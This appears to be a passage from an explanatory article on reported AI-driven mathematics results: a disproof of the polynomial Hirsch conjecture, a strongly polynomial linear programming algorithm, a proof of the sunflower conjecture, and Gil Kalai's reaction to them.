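OpenAI's theorem is that no such bound exists. Kalai states it for simple polytopes (those with exactly d edges meeting at each corner) that have 2d facets, as a d-dimensional cube does. No fixed power of d bounds their diameters. Huiberts describes a stronger version in which a single step can connect any two corners of the same s-dimensional face. The diameter still grows faster than any polynomial in n, even if s grows with n, provided that s grows more slowly than every positive power of n. The Kalai–Kleitman bound still holds, so the maximum diameter grows faster than any polynomial but is at most n^(log₂ d + 2).

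Huiberts believed the result without looking at the proof, because it came with a Lean certificate. That seems reasonable, though the certificate does not show how the model found the proof. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI did not disclose what it had asked the model, how much computing time the work took or how much people had steered it. In Kalai's early tests, by contrast, readers could see the conversation but had to judge the mathematics for themselves.

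The practical effect is small. The smallest polytope in the construction has dimension 10^(10^19), according to an AI system Huiberts consulted. Real simplex programs also don't move exactly from corner to corner. They often perturb the constraints slightly, and Huiberts and her colleagues had already proved that a method of this kind runs in polynomial time.

OpenAI also released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, in which the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. This is compatible with the Hirsch result because an algorithm for linear programming doesn't have to follow the edges.

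### The sunflower conjecture is true

A sunflower is a collection of sets in which every two sets have exactly the same elements in common. For example, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {1, 6, 7} form a sunflower with three petals, because any two of them share the element 1 and nothing else. If you replace the third set with {2, 4, 6}, the sets no longer form a sunflower, because different pairs share different elements. Sets also form a sunflower if no two of them share an element.

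Erdős and Richard Rado asked how many sets of size w you need before a sunflower with a given number of petals is unavoidable. For three petals and sets of size 2, the answer is 7. Six pairs aren't always enough, because the sides of two separate triangles contain no three-petal sunflower. In 1960 Erdős and Rado proved that more than w! × 2^w sets always suffice for three petals. They conjectured that the factorial was unnecessary and that C^w sets would suffice for some constant C. C would be larger for more petals but still wouldn't depend on w.

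Growth must be at least exponential. Given w separate pairs of elements, there are 2^w sets that contain exactly one element from each pair. For any three of these sets, two agree and the third differs on some pair, so one element belongs to exactly two of the three sets, which is impossible in a sunflower.

Polymath10 worked on the conjecture in 2015 and 2016 without settling it. In 2019 Ryan Alweiss, Shachar Lovett, Kewen Wu and Jiapeng Zhang reduced the factorial to roughly (log w)^w, which is far smaller but still more than exponential. Kalai has project pages on this result and on a homological approach, which uses ideas from topology. The OpenAI paper removes the logarithm and proves the exponential bound that Erdős and Rado conjectured.

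### Kalai's reaction

Kalai heard about the linear programming results in an email from the mathematician Jesús De Loera. In his post of 28 November he wrote that there were "major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics", many of them related to questions he had posed or studied. He was "especially happy" about the progress on the diameter problem. AI had settled two problems on which he had run public projects, and he looked back on those projects as "an interesting mathematical experience".

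This is a clear change from the start of the year, when Kalai hoped that AI tools might be useful for research but wasn't sure whether that hope was naive. He was already hopeful then, and the biggest change was in his estimate of what the tools had achieved.

Kalai has a page on his blog titled "Will AI take over mathematics?". He touched on the same question in *Three Interviews*, between the May and November results, while explaining why work on quantum computers would still have value if, as he expects, they never succeed at scale. He believes that people's work has scientific, intellectual and personal value even when things don't go their way. He thinks the same of research in general, even if AI one day becomes able to replace some researchers.
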